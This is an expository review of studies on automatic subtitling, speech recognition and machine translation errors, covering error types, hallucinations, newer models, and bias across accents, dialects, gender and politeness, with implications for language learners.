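Between May and October 2025, Schlüter and colleagues used three consumer tools, HappyScribe, CapCut and Amberscript, to produce German subtitles from the English soundtrack of an American police drama, *Aquarius*. They used the first eight minutes of one episode, which have background music, many changes of speaker, and both fast and slow speech. A trained rater compared the results with human-made English and German subtitles and scored them with the FAR model, where a higher penalty means lower quality.

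| Penalty | HappyScribe | CapCut | Amberscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence (meaning) | 0.574 | 1.071 | 0.871 |
| Acceptability (correct, natural German) | 0.096 | 0.333 | 0.186 |
| Readability | 0.191 | 0.321 | 0.471 |

The published table has no unit, but the scores fit penalty points per subtitle, which is how Pedersen designed the model. HappyScribe's scores equal 54, 9 and 18 points divided by 94 subtitles, close to the 93 the researchers counted in its output. The other two columns fit totals of 84 and 70 subtitles. If the rater also used Pedersen's weights, a standard error of meaning adds 1 point. CapCut's score of 1.071 is then equivalent to slightly more than one such error per subtitle, and the score of HappyScribe, the best of the three, to more than one for every two subtitles.

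Errors of meaning make up most of the penalties, partly because FAR counts them double. Without the doubling, they would account for 50% of HappyScribe's total, 45% of CapCut's and 40% of Amberscript's, and Amberscript's larger problem would be readability.

### From misheard words to missing full stops

CapCut had the worst score for meaning, largely because of speech recognition errors. It subtitled a character's line "That'd be illegal. I'm a cop" in German as *Und ein bisschen neuer Look* ("And a slightly new look"). CapCut generates English captions first and then translates them, so a learner who displayed both would probably have seen the same mistake in both languages.

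Other errors occurred even though the English was clear. A character says "she's gone" of a daughter who has disappeared, and HappyScribe translated this as *Sie ist tot* ("She is dead"). This fluent error is of the most damaging kind because the German is faultless and a death is plausible in a police drama. "Gone" can also mean "dead", so a German learner who compared the two lines would see nothing wrong. None of the tools recognised that "plow" is sexual slang in "I plow them all eventually". One translation has the speaker ploughing them up like a field, and another has the speaker going through them like a pile of papers.

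Names caused errors in both speech recognition and translation. Amberscript turned Ron Kellaher into Juan Kealoha, which looks like a recognition error. A character called Cut became *Schnitt* ("a cut") or *schneiden* ("to cut") because the software translated the name as an ordinary word. John Wayne's name stayed correct, perhaps because it is so common in the text such programs are trained on.

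The tools often translated idioms word for word. CapCut rendered "Now that's what I'm talking about" as *das ist was ich spreche*, roughly "that is what I speak", which a German would not say. CapCut and Amberscript both translated "orchestrated" as *orchestriert*, while HappyScribe used the better *inszeniert* ("staged"). Literal translations let learners match words across the two lines, but CapCut's version of the idiom hides that the English phrase expresses approval.

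German also has a formal "you", *Sie*, and an informal one, *du*. All three tools switched between them within four consecutive subtitles, although the characters should have used *du* throughout. The English "you" doesn't show which form is needed, so a program has to work out the relationship between the speakers and then apply its choice consistently. The switching would merely seem odd to a German speaker learning English, but it would mislead an English speaker studying German from the subtitles about when Germans say *du*.

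The automatic subtitling tools dropped words essential to the meaning, and sometimes whole sentences. Human subtitlers also leave out words, but they choose words viewers can do without, often because the picture supplies the information.

The remaining errors concern the form of the subtitles. CapCut used hardly any commas, full stops or question marks, so viewers could not reliably tell a question from a statement. Amberscript often split sentences in the wrong place. Its first subtitle, for example, ran *Zuvor bei Aquarius* ("Previously on Aquarius") together with the beginning of the next sentence. It also marked changes of speaker with dashes, but sometimes divided one person's sentence between two speakers.

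Automatic scores barely reflect most of these problems. The Flesch readability scores hardly differed, but the researchers had to fix one of the worst faults in CapCut's text, its missing punctuation, before they could calculate its score. The formula also cannot detect a poor choice of word. Where the human subtitler wrote *interne Ermittlung* ("internal investigation"), HappyScribe had *Innenrevision* ("internal audit"), and the other two had *Dienstaufsichtsbehörde* ("disciplinary authority"), a long official term. BERTScore put HappyScribe at about 81 and Amberscript at about 79, although Amberscript's penalty for meaning was one and a half times as high.

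The penalties come from one rater and one clip, and a drama full of slang is harder to subtitle than a prepared lecture. The ranking of the tools might change with another video, and the companies may have updated all three since 2025. The types of error are less likely to be specific to this clip. Schlüter and colleagues cite Lea Hof's 2025 comparison of YouTube and Whisper on German and English, which also found bad sentence breaks, missing punctuation, omissions and unnatural translations.

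### Fish burgers in Kurdistan

*YouTube Videos Subtitling in the Age of AI* (Ahmed and Abdul Rahman, 2026), a study from the University of Mosul, shows more clearly how errors pass from the English captions to the Arabic translation, because it prints the two side by side. Ahmed and Abdul Rahman examined about ten minutes of a film in which a former British soldier returns to Iraq. They scored YouTube's automatic Arabic subtitles with the NTR model, which separates recognition errors from translation errors.

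| Source of error | Minor | Major | Critical | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 40 | 13 | 7 | 23.5 |
| Translation | 44 | 9 | 0 | 15.5 |

The subtitles contain 880 words, so the accuracy is (880 − 39) / 880, or 95.6% (the paper reports 95.7%). Ahmed and Abdul Rahman call this good, but it is well below the model's pass mark of 98%.

All seven critical errors began in the speech recogniser, and the translation program then translated the wrong words into Arabic. Six of the errors were misrecognised names. The Peshmerga, the Kurdish armed forces, became "fish burger" in one caption, so Arabic viewers read about a female fish burger flying the flag. In another caption they became "fresh murgo". The Mosul gate twice became the "muzzle gate", the town of Al-Amadiya became "Ahmadiyya", and Saddam became "Salem". In the seventh error, "the door to war" became "the door to wall".

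The name of an animal activist, Blend, caused the same problem as Cut in the German study. The English caption put the name in lower case, and one Arabic subtitle translated it as "mixture" in a sentence about Blend having paid thousands of dollars for some captive bears. The speech recogniser got the word right, but the missing capital letter left the translation program with less evidence that it was a name.

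In one place, the Arabic contained "for their crime" although those words were missing from the English caption. Either the translation program supplied the missing words by chance, or YouTube translated a different version of the transcript from the one on the screen. If the second explanation is right, learners cannot assume that the two lines of a bilingual caption always come from the same text.

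The 95.6% is probably too low as a measure of speech recognition. Nearly half the recognition penalty, 10.75 points, is for on-screen text missing from the captions, which a speech recogniser could not have captured because it processes only sound. Ahmed and Abdul Rahman also counted each missing word separately, whereas NTR normally scores units of meaning. Without those penalties, accuracy would be 96.8%, which is still a fail.

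They also judged 12 of the 102 subtitles badly divided and found four that stayed up for four or five seconds after the speaker had stopped. They still gave the technical side 97%, a score that gives font and text position as much weight as timing. The film dates from about 2018, since its presenter returns 15 years after serving in the 2003 war, and YouTube may have captioned it with a speech recogniser it no longer uses.

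Ben-milad (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT-Generating Arabic Subtitles*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 TED's rules on line length and the official English transcripts of three short TED talks, which ruled out speech recognition errors. The program largely kept to the rules, partly by cutting content. Omissions were the most common type of error, at 24% of the total, and 12% were sentences so compressed that they lost information. Ben-milad classed 48% of the errors as minor, 32% as standard and 20% as serious. One serious error turned the "boot blacking factory" where Charles Dickens worked, which made shoe polish, into a shoe factory.

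The severity ratings need some caution. In the English transcript of one talk, Christian rulers "had a mathematician murdered". ChatGPT's Arabic translation was that the rulers killed the scholar, which Ben-milad counts as a serious error because it turns an order to kill into a direct killing. But ChatGPT was closer to the original than the human subtitle used for comparison, which misreads the English grammar as meaning that the rulers had a mathematician who was killed, and so loses their responsibility. The ChatGPT model tested was also outdated by the time the study appeared in June 2026, as Ben-milad acknowledges in calling for tests of more advanced models.

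Other work on English and Arabic has found similar results. Ben-milad cites a 2025 study in which Farghal and Ammari compared automatic subtitles on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. YouTube's were the best, but all three platforms mistranslated colloquial, idiomatic and dialect expressions.

### Text that nobody spoke

"Fish burger" sounds a little like "Peshmerga", but some errors have no such connection to the recording. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (2025), which tested speech recognition on older Dutch speakers, distinguishes three kinds of error. In a mishearing, the output sounds like the speech, as when "the sky" becomes "this guy". In a hallucination, the output is unrelated to the speech in both sound and meaning. In looping, the recogniser repeats words it has already produced, as in "Welcome to Amsterdam to Amsterdam to Amsterdam".

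Hallucinations can occur when the sound is faint or confusing, because the recogniser may then produce words based on patterns it learned in training. Suppose the film about bats has ten seconds of wind and no narration. A recogniser trained on online videos might caption the wind as "Thanks for watching", since many videos contain that phrase.

The Dutch researchers similarly identified five hallucinations among the ten examples they printed from the 50 transcripts with the highest word error rates. They thought two of these probably came from video transcripts in Whisper's training data. All 50 transcripts had a word error rate of at least 200%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. These were the worst cases, so they do not show how often an ordinary viewer would see invented text.

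The distinction between mishearings and hallucinations matters to learners because a misheard phrase sounds something like what was said. A learner who suspects "fish burger" is wrong can replay the moment, say the words aloud and perhaps work out the right name. A hallucinated sentence offers no such clue, and it may be perfectly good English, so the learner may not suspect an error.

Analysts cannot always tell the two apart afterwards. Schlüter and colleagues attribute CapCut's "slightly new look" to speech recognition, but they do not print the English caption behind it, so the error could be either. The Mosul film has a related fault in its sound labels, where YouTube's caption was "[Applause]" when a released bear charged into the crowd and people screamed.

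Newer speech recognisers still invent text. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the organisers of the main translation competition transcribed YouTube clips with Whisper large-v3. The organisers went back to large-v2 where the newer model hallucinated or left out punctuation in English or Czech.

### How newer models compare

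Better translation tools exist than the ones in these studies. In the 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 translation systems, including large language models and popular online services, and professional annotators rated the output for about half of the 30 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead in 14 pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs where they were compared with the systems. These results suggest that a leading model, given the right English text, would avoid many of the literal and clumsy translations in the *Aquarius* subtitles. However, the competition did not use that clip, and it scored English-to-German translation only automatically.

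Speech was the hardest material in the competition. The systems had to translate 30 to 50 second clips from YouTube, using either the sound or an automatic transcript. Kocmi and colleagues think recognition errors probably made speech difficult. Literary text was the easiest, but the comparison is unfair because the organisers selected especially difficult passages for speech, news and social media but not for literature. Speech was still harder than news and social media, so the selection does not fully explain its difficulty.

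The competition's results also confirmed the organisers' earlier warning about automatic rankings. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had the best automatic scores in every language pair except one, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the leaders. In additional tests, even the best systems had difficulty with non-standard language, specialised terms and, in some language pairs, grammatical gender.

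Subtitle translation systems vary widely in quality. In Wong and Weng's tests of English to Chinese, Qwen3.8, a language model with 27 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.60 against Google Translate when it was given the three preceding subtitles. NLLB-200, an older open model that was given only the current subtitle, had a win rate of 0.09.

Jin and colleagues built a team of LLM agents to translate television subtitles. Human raters gave its subtitles 4.50 out of 5, the best result in the comparison. In the automatic scoring system that Jin and colleagues used, accuracy counts for 30% of the score, and matters such as formality and profanity count for 12%. Line breaks, line length and the number of lines together count for 6%, so a system that divided sentences as badly as Amberscript did would lose few points.

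*North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from Cohere, describes an older test set, WMT24++, as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 WMT competition's test set as significantly harder. It also describes a better way to evaluate translated speech, in which the LLM judge receives a transcript that people have corrected, so it can penalise a translation that repeats a speech recogniser's mistake. For 2026, WMT planned to test formal and informal address, which all three German tools got wrong, and added a separate task on translating video subtitles.

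IWSLT, the main competition for speech translation, comes closer to testing the full task of subtitling. Its *Subtitling track* (2026) requires systems to work from the soundtrack, keep in time with the voices, and respect limits on reading speed, line length and number of lines. *AppTek's Automatic Speech Translation* (2025), an entry in the competition, shortens its translations to fit those limits while trying to keep the most important information. This is closer to what a human subtitler does than leaving out whatever doesn't fit.

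Speech recognition may be improving more slowly than translation. *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track* (2026) gives official results for an entry in another part of IWSLT. The team's new system translated speech better than its 2025 system, despite using a smaller language model. But its English word error rate was 13.6%, or about one word in seven, which was 0.2 points worse than the year before. It is a research system, and larger commercial products may do better.

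*Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) compares a new system with eight IWSLT entries and with live translators from Google and OpenAI. It measures delay and translation quality, but not how sentences are divided on the screen.

A translation can also have the right words but miss the speaker's intention, such as reluctance or irony. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well speech-to-speech systems convey this intention. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale. Subtitles don't carry the speaker's voice, although viewers can still hear it in the original audio.

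### When the recogniser and the learner fail together

*Exploiting Automatic Speech Recognition Errors to Enhance Partial and Synchronized Caption* (Mirzaei, Meshgi and Kawahara, 2019) describes work at Kyoto University on captions that show only the difficult words, so that learners have to listen for the rest. The first version chose words that were rare, specialised or spoken quickly, but it missed other problems, such as places where listeners cannot tell where one word ends and the next begins. The researchers suspected that a speech recogniser would make mistakes in many of the same places, and that they could use its errors to choose which words to display.

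Researchers ran 70 TED talks through a speech recogniser called Julius, which got 21% of the words wrong. For each of the 36,193 words that Julius had replaced with a different word, an annotator judged whether a learner might make the same mistake and whether seeing the correct word would help. Among the errors that the first version of the captions would have missed, four types were usually useful.

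| Type of error | Example | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| Words that differ by one sound | "fund" for "fun" | 86% |
| Words that sound the same | "see" for "sea" | 82% |
| Negatives | "can't" for "can" | 72% |
| Wrong word boundaries | "in close" for "enclose" | 64% |

Most other errors were not useful. Less than 1% of the errors in articles and other determiners were useful, since learners can normally work those words out from the context.

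Next, 21 Japanese and Chinese students watched short passages from 20 talks. The video stopped without warning, and the students typed the last few words they had heard. They scored 85% on passages that the recogniser had transcribed correctly and 16% on passages where it had made one of the four types of error.

This difference exaggerates how well recognition errors predict difficulty. The researchers chose hard passages from the four types they already expected to be hard, and easy passages that the recogniser had got right and their caption system had also rated as easy. A stricter test would compare errors of every type with correct passages of similar speed and vocabulary.

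A second experiment is more convincing. Mirzaei and colleagues gave 38 less advanced students either the original captions or a new version that used the recognition errors. Both versions showed the same number of words from each test phrase. The students then chose which of two sentences meant the same as the one they had just heard. They were right 76% of the time with the new captions but only 51% with the original ones, which is no better than guessing. The errors evidently helped the system choose better words, at least in the selected passages.

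The method dates from when speech recognisers were less accurate. Mirzaei and colleagues wanted an accuracy of around 80% and warned that above 90% there would be too few useful errors. They suggested deliberately making a recogniser worse, or using the alternatives it generated but did not output. Hallucinations are a further problem, because a sentence invented over wind or music does not mark a word that learners would find hard to hear.

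No one seems to have directly repeated the Kyoto experiments with a current recogniser, but *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) tests part of the idea. The researchers played Whisper 72 phrases in a synthetic voice, with target words that could not be guessed from context. Whisper's error rate was 21.4%, compared with the 5% to 10% they expected, and it recognised the target words only slightly better than L2 listeners did. Adjusting the length of the vowels to make the voice clearer helped the L2 listeners but brought no similar improvement for Whisper, so the two apparently had trouble with the same words for different reasons.

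## Bias across speakers, languages and social groups

An error analysis of one film cannot show whether software works less well for some speakers than others. The speakers differ in accent, but also in what they say, how fast they talk and how close they are to a microphone. To isolate the effect of accent, researchers carry out audits, in which they run speech from two or more groups through the same software, keep everything else as similar as possible and compare the error rates. Translation audits use the same method with sentences that differ in one feature.

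### What an audit compares

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested four commercial recognisers on recordings of 16 speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Every speaker read the same list of words inside the sentence "write ___ today", so vocabulary and grammar could not cause differences between speakers. Four speakers came from each of four groups, including ChicanX speakers (Americans of Mexican descent) and the Yakama, a Native American people. The table gives each recogniser's WER in 2022.

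| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

White speakers had the lowest average error rate, but the choice of recogniser could matter more than the speaker's group. Amazon's recogniser made fewer errors on its worst-served group (13%) than Apple's made on its best-served group (14%). Each group had only four people, so one unusual voice could change its average a lot. The test also left out conversation, where dialect features are more frequent, so it may understate the gaps between groups in film captions.

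The gap between two groups' error rates can shrink in percentage points while growing as a ratio. If the rates fall from 20% and 10% to 6% and 2%, the difference drops from 10 points to 4, but the first group goes from twice as many errors to three times as many. The difference in points is more useful to somebody reading captions, since it shows how many extra wrong words to expect per hundred.

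### English accents and dialects

In the best-known audit, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports that the gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, which pointed to pronunciation rather than vocabulary as the cause.

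One objection is that if two groups' speech comes from different collections, a recogniser may do worse on one of them because of its sound quality. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) returned to the racial gap with this problem in mind. Scott and colleagues used recordings from one collection of consistent quality and still found a gap, although a smaller one.

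In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models and more training data close such gaps without special effort. They evaluated 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used in their own evaluations. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English in readings from *The Little Prince*.

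The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the recogniser that performed best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which contained the Irish recordings, the gap widened again with the latest releases.

Some newer systems were much worse than older ones. On one set of short sentences, the WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the version of Whisper that preceded it in the series. This comparison calls for some caution, because Meta designed MMS to cover more than a thousand languages and Whisper's users did not have to switch to it. But it shows that newer systems do not always produce better captions for every accent.

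Metzger and colleagues suggest a reason. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported accounted for accent diversity at all, so a developer could release a model that had become worse for a minority accent without noticing. The audit has limits. The gaps it reports are for the worst-served accent in each set, so most speakers face smaller ones. Its series of 16 systems may be too short to reveal a slow improvement and includes none from 2026.

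Dialects differ in grammar as well as sound. Mojarad and Tang tested five speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers of African American English, looking at two regular features of the dialect. Speakers may shorten a final pair of consonants, so that "test" sounds like "tes'", or leave out "is" and "are", as in "They walking too fast". The shortened consonants mainly caused errors in the word itself, while the missing verb did more to raise the error rate of the whole utterance. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, but neither clearly worsened the other. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

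A learner watching an interview with such a speaker might see garbled text, or a caption with "are" added. Garbled text could suggest that the person speaks badly. Adding "are" would hide a grammatical pattern of a dialect that more than 30 million people speak every day, according to *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023). These effects on learners are plausible, but the audits measured only the software.

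Biases can also combine. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes an audit of four American dialects in which speech recognisers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. Separate averages for women and for each dialect would have hidden part of that result.

### Spanish captions on YouTube

YouTube has a single option for automatic Spanish captions, whether the speaker comes from Lima or Buenos Aires. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, uploaded recordings of 278 speakers from seven parts of Latin America and compared the captions with human transcripts.

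| Origin of speakers | WER |
|---|---|
| Puerto Rico (women only) | 16% |
| Mexico | 18% |
| Peru | 20% |
| Chile, Colombia, Venezuela | 22% |
| Argentina | 24% |

The evidence is too weak to conclude that YouTube captions Mexican Spanish better than Argentinian. The Mexican recordings were spontaneous talks from TEDx events, while the others were mostly scripted sentences. The Puerto Rican result comes from five women. The Mexican figures also contain a mistake, since rates of 19% for women and 20% for men cannot produce an overall rate of 18%. Most importantly, when Jimenez and Kern took the loudness of the recordings into account, the differences between countries were no longer significant. Some of the apparent dialect bias may therefore come from how people recorded themselves.

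The results for men and women are more reassuring. Jimenez and Kern found a WER of 21% for men and 20% for women, whereas a 2017 audit of YouTube's English captions found 37% for men and 51% for women. The two studies used different languages and recordings, so comparing them cannot show how much YouTube has improved. Jimenez and Kern did not test speakers from Spain, whose variety of Spanish many learners study.

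### Learners as speakers

Captions also transcribe learners' own speech, for example in online classes. In *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR*, Sun, Zhu and Shi (2025) tested Whisper-small on learners of English at different levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR). WER was nearly 17% for elementary (A2) learners and under 8% for advanced (C1) learners. Missing and added words made up more than half of all errors, which suggests that hesitations and pauses cause about as many errors as accent does. Whisper-small is one of the smaller Whisper models, and stronger recognisers would probably make fewer errors at every level.

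Other tests also find higher error rates for L2 speakers. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) cites such results for Google, Amazon and Microsoft as well as Whisper. However, in a British test reported in *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026), three recognisers showed no significant overall difference between monolingual and multilingual speakers, although two of them did worse with Somali speakers. Multilingual people in Britain may have spoken English for decades, so this result is weak evidence about beginners.

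Captions with a low word error rate (WER) can still mislead learners. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) explains that a recogniser may replace what a learner said with the correct form. Suppose a student says "Yesterday she go home" and the caption reads "Yesterday she went home". WER counts only one error in four words, but a student who used the caption to check the sentence would wrongly conclude that the verb was right. A teacher reading the transcript would miss the mistake too.

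### How viewers judge the speaker

Subtitle errors can also affect what viewers think of the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 American adults two one-minute clips of talks by Indian entrepreneurs, one with accurate English subtitles and one with faulty ones. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, which turned "left my corporate job" into "met my pocket job".

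Some participants heard both talks in an Indian-accented voice and the others in an American-accented one. The researchers laid these AI-generated voices over the same video to keep the speaker's face and gestures constant. After each clip, viewers rated the speaker and the content on a five-point scale, including how knowledgeable the speaker seemed and how clear the main points were.

| Average rating out of 5 | Faulty subtitles | Accurate subtitles |
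|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian-accented voice | 3.48 | 3.98 |
| Speaker, American-accented voice | 3.43 | 3.88 |
| Content, Indian-accented voice | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Content, American-accented voice | 3.80 | 4.26 |

Kadoma and colleagues found that faulty subtitles lowered every rating, and the effect was significant for both speaker and content. Viewers rated the speaker as less knowledgeable, though the software had made the mistakes. The researchers did not ask whether viewers blamed the speaker or the subtitles.

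Accent made no significant difference, but the experiment was a weak test of accent. In a preliminary study, other viewers rated how American the voices sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. The Indian-accented version averaged 18, and the version meant to sound American averaged only 27. An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) found that accent affected how people judged captions, and that errors did not affect their view of the speaker. That experiment used different speakers for the different accents, so the speakers' appearance and manner could have influenced the results.

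The subtitles in Kadoma and colleagues' experiment were also unusually inaccurate. The researchers used the worst of the seven services they tried and, for each clip, chose the less accurate of two transcripts. The average word error rate was 32%, compared with about 19% for YouTube on the same clips. More typical captions might do less damage to a speaker's reputation.

If recognisers make more mistakes with a particular accent, its speakers should lose more from this effect. This is a reasonable inference from two separate findings, but Kadoma and colleagues did not test it, because they used the same subtitles for both accents. Their viewers were also not language learners. Learners might be more forgiving because they notice fewer errors, or harsher because a learner who cannot match the voice to the text may decide that the speaker pronounces words badly.

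Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that speech recognition failures made African American users feel "othered". Errors can also carry over into formal assessments, as Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found with programs that rated tutors' teaching. In human transcripts, Black tutors led better discussions than white tutors, but this advantage disappeared when the programs used automatic transcripts.

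### He, she and the missing pronoun

Translating the English word "guide" into Spanish required one choice of gender. The Basque sentence *Medikuak erizainari deitu dio* ("The doctor has called the nurse") requires two, because Basque has no grammatical gender and neither noun shows whether the person is a man or a woman.

| Doctor | Nurse | Spanish translation |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | *El médico ha llamado al enfermero* |
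| Man | Woman | *El médico ha llamado a la enfermera* |
| Woman | Man | *La médica ha llamado al enfermero* |
| Woman | Woman | *La médica ha llamado a la enfermera* |

All four translations are defensible, but a program that always produces the second follows a stereotype. An English translation doesn't require this choice here, but it needs "he", "she" or "they" if the next line is *Berandu dator* ("is running late"), which has no pronoun in Basque. Viewers may be able to see that the doctor is a woman, but a program that works only from text cannot.

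*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 translation programs, including GPT-5 and Google Translate, on 1,827 Basque sentences about people in various jobs. For each job, it compared the share of translations that were masculine with the share of workers in that job in the Basque Country who are men. All the programs favoured masculine forms in both Spanish and French. "Nurse" was the only job that several programs consistently translated as feminine.

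The most extreme case was "housekeeper". Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, yet masculine forms were about 24 times as common in the Spanish translations as the labour statistics would predict. This ratio exaggerates the bias because only 3.5% of housekeepers are men, so even a program that chose the gender by coin toss would produce 14 times as many masculine forms as predicted.

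What counts as a fair translation is also debatable. Spanish and French use the masculine by default when a person's sex is unknown, so a masculine translation may just follow convention, but convention cannot explain why the same programs treat nurses differently. A program that matched the labour statistics would make nearly every housekeeper a woman, which is also a stereotype. The programs' choices followed the real proportions to some extent. In Spanish, GPT-5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match).

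Murillo and colleagues also translated in the other direction, from Spanish and English into Basque, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the person's gender. Most programs translated both versions about equally well. The bias therefore appeared mainly where the program had to choose a gender, and much less in overall translation quality.

Translation systems show a similar preference when choosing English pronouns. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation between English and six languages, including Persian, Indonesian and Finnish, with 3,950 short scenarios. In contexts of leadership and professional success, Google Translate and GPT-4 chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones. GPT-4 is now an old model, but GPT-5's results in Basque suggest that the preference has persisted.

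Sometimes the source sentence makes a person's gender clear, and a translation that uses the wrong gender is then clearly an error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) gives the example "The farmer bought a book from the writer and paid her". "Her" refers to the writer, so a French translation needs the feminine *l'auteure*. Results from tests of this kind are easier to interpret because scoring them doesn't require deciding which gender would be a fair default.

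A Spanish learner who relies on machine translation may rarely see *la médica* and come to think it unusual or incorrect. Teng's finding that frequent words are easier to learn makes this plausible. A learner might also pick up a false rule, such as that *enfermera* means any nurse. No study seems to have tested either effect directly with learners.

### Politeness and national varieties

English "you" gives a translation program little information about how much respect to express, as the German tools showed when they switched between *Sie* and *du*. Japanese requires many more choices. Verb forms signal respect and social distance, and speakers also have to choose between a title, a surname and a first name, or avoid naming the other person, as *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) explains. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), systems that translate from English often produce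 Japanese that is too casual, or use polite forms wrongly. When translating from Japanese, they have to fill in omitted subjects and may refer to a woman as "he".

Hindi has respectful forms even for people who are not present. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) found such forms in 86.6% of cases in Hindi Wikipedia, but in only 56.1% when GPT-4o translated text that named the person. In Bengali, most models used respectful forms more often than Wikipedia did, at least when writing their own text. Because models can use these forms too rarely or too often, a learner could not correct the errors by always choosing the politer form. An encyclopedia is also a poor standard for film dialogue, in which friends and enemies would use fewer respectful forms.

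Errors in politeness may affect learners more than most other errors do. Learners may discover a wrong noun when a sentence makes no sense, but if they address a teacher the way they would address a close friend, they will still be understood, and the teacher may not point out the rudeness. No experiment appears to have tested how much learners pick up such errors from subtitles.

Programs can also favour one variety of a language over another. The clearest evidence comes from Almaghout and colleagues, who found formal Arabic where the instructions asked for Egyptian. A learner who copied it in a Cairo market would sound too formal. In Argentina, the informal "you" is *vos*, whereas many other Spanish speakers say *tú*. If a program always chose *tú*, its Spanish would be correct but would teach the wrong form to somebody moving to Buenos Aires. There seems to be no comparable count of how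 often translation programs do this in Spanish.

### Languages with less data

YouTube offers automatic captions in Basque, Galician and Zulu, but not in Catalan, Urdu or Yoruba. A learner of Urdu therefore depends on captions that somebody has written or uploaded. Live streams have automatic captions only in English.

The quality of automatic captions varies. Kuhn and Zimmermann found an average word error rate across 52 languages that was at least four times that of the best service in their separate English test. The two tests used different recordings and recognisers, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap.

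Evidence on translation can be even less precise. In *From Syntax to Semantics*, Chhipa and Dixit interviewed 21 academics who teach Hindi or Gujarati at universities in Gujarat. The academics praised AI translation for its speed and low cost, but reported errors in spelling and vowel signs and confusion between words with several meanings. Such errors matter to a beginner who is still learning the script. But interviews cannot show how common these errors are, or whether they are more common than in Spanish or French.

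A recogniser that supports a language may still work poorly for some of its speakers. Meta's Omnilingual recogniser covers more than 1,600 languages, but its developers reported no tests specifically on English accents. In Metzger and colleagues' audit, its WER on spontaneous English from speakers with one particular L2 accent was 15.4 points higher than that of a recogniser released four months earlier. A dialect can have little data even when its language has plenty. African American English makes up less than 0.2% of the documents in the open collections that Mojarad and Tang cite, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English.

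### Words YouTube leaves blank

Some differences between speech and captions are deliberate. By default, YouTube shows "[ __ ]" in place of potentially inappropriate words. This setting also covers automatically translated subtitles, but it does not change the soundtrack or captions that people have edited. Only the channel owner can turn it off, so a learner who wants to see the word has to look for it elsewhere.

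YouTube's stated aim is to stop such words from appearing by mistake, which can make an innocent speaker seem to swear. However, if the recogniser mistakes an ordinary word for an offensive one, viewers see a blank and may still assume that the speaker swore. This might happen more often to speakers whose accents cause more recognition errors, but it would take an audit to establish that.

The blank usefully warns a learner not to repeat the word at work, but it does not show what the word means or whether it is a mild expression or a serious insult. Two characters may use different words, one as a joke between friends and the other as a threat, and the captions will show the same blank for both. When both lines of a bilingual caption have the blank, the learner cannot use the translation to tell the two words apart.

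### What reduces bias

Training a recogniser further on speech from the people it serves badly can reduce average errors but increase them for some of those people. When Sun and colleagues retrained a model on 28 hours of learners' English, average WER fell from 10.2% to 9.2%, but WER for A2 learners rose by about a fifth. A2 learners' speech made up less than 3% of the words in the collection. In a development test, the retrained model added 295 words that A2 learners had not said, 224 of which were "and".

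Sun and colleagues corrected this by training the model to estimate each speaker's level as well as transcribe the words, and by giving it extra copies of A2 recordings with small parts of the sound hidden. Together, these changes lowered average WER to 7.2% and cut the A2 rate by about 6 points compared with the first attempt, though A2 learners still had the highest error rate. Average WER alone would have made the first attempt look successful.

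Adding training data may also fail to remove bias. Ezema and colleagues reduced the errors for Black tutors by training a recogniser on Black speech, but could not eliminate the gap or its effect on the tutors' ratings. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which equal amounts of training data from each dialect still produced unequal results. They recommend training on the specific features that cause errors, such as the missing "is" and "are".

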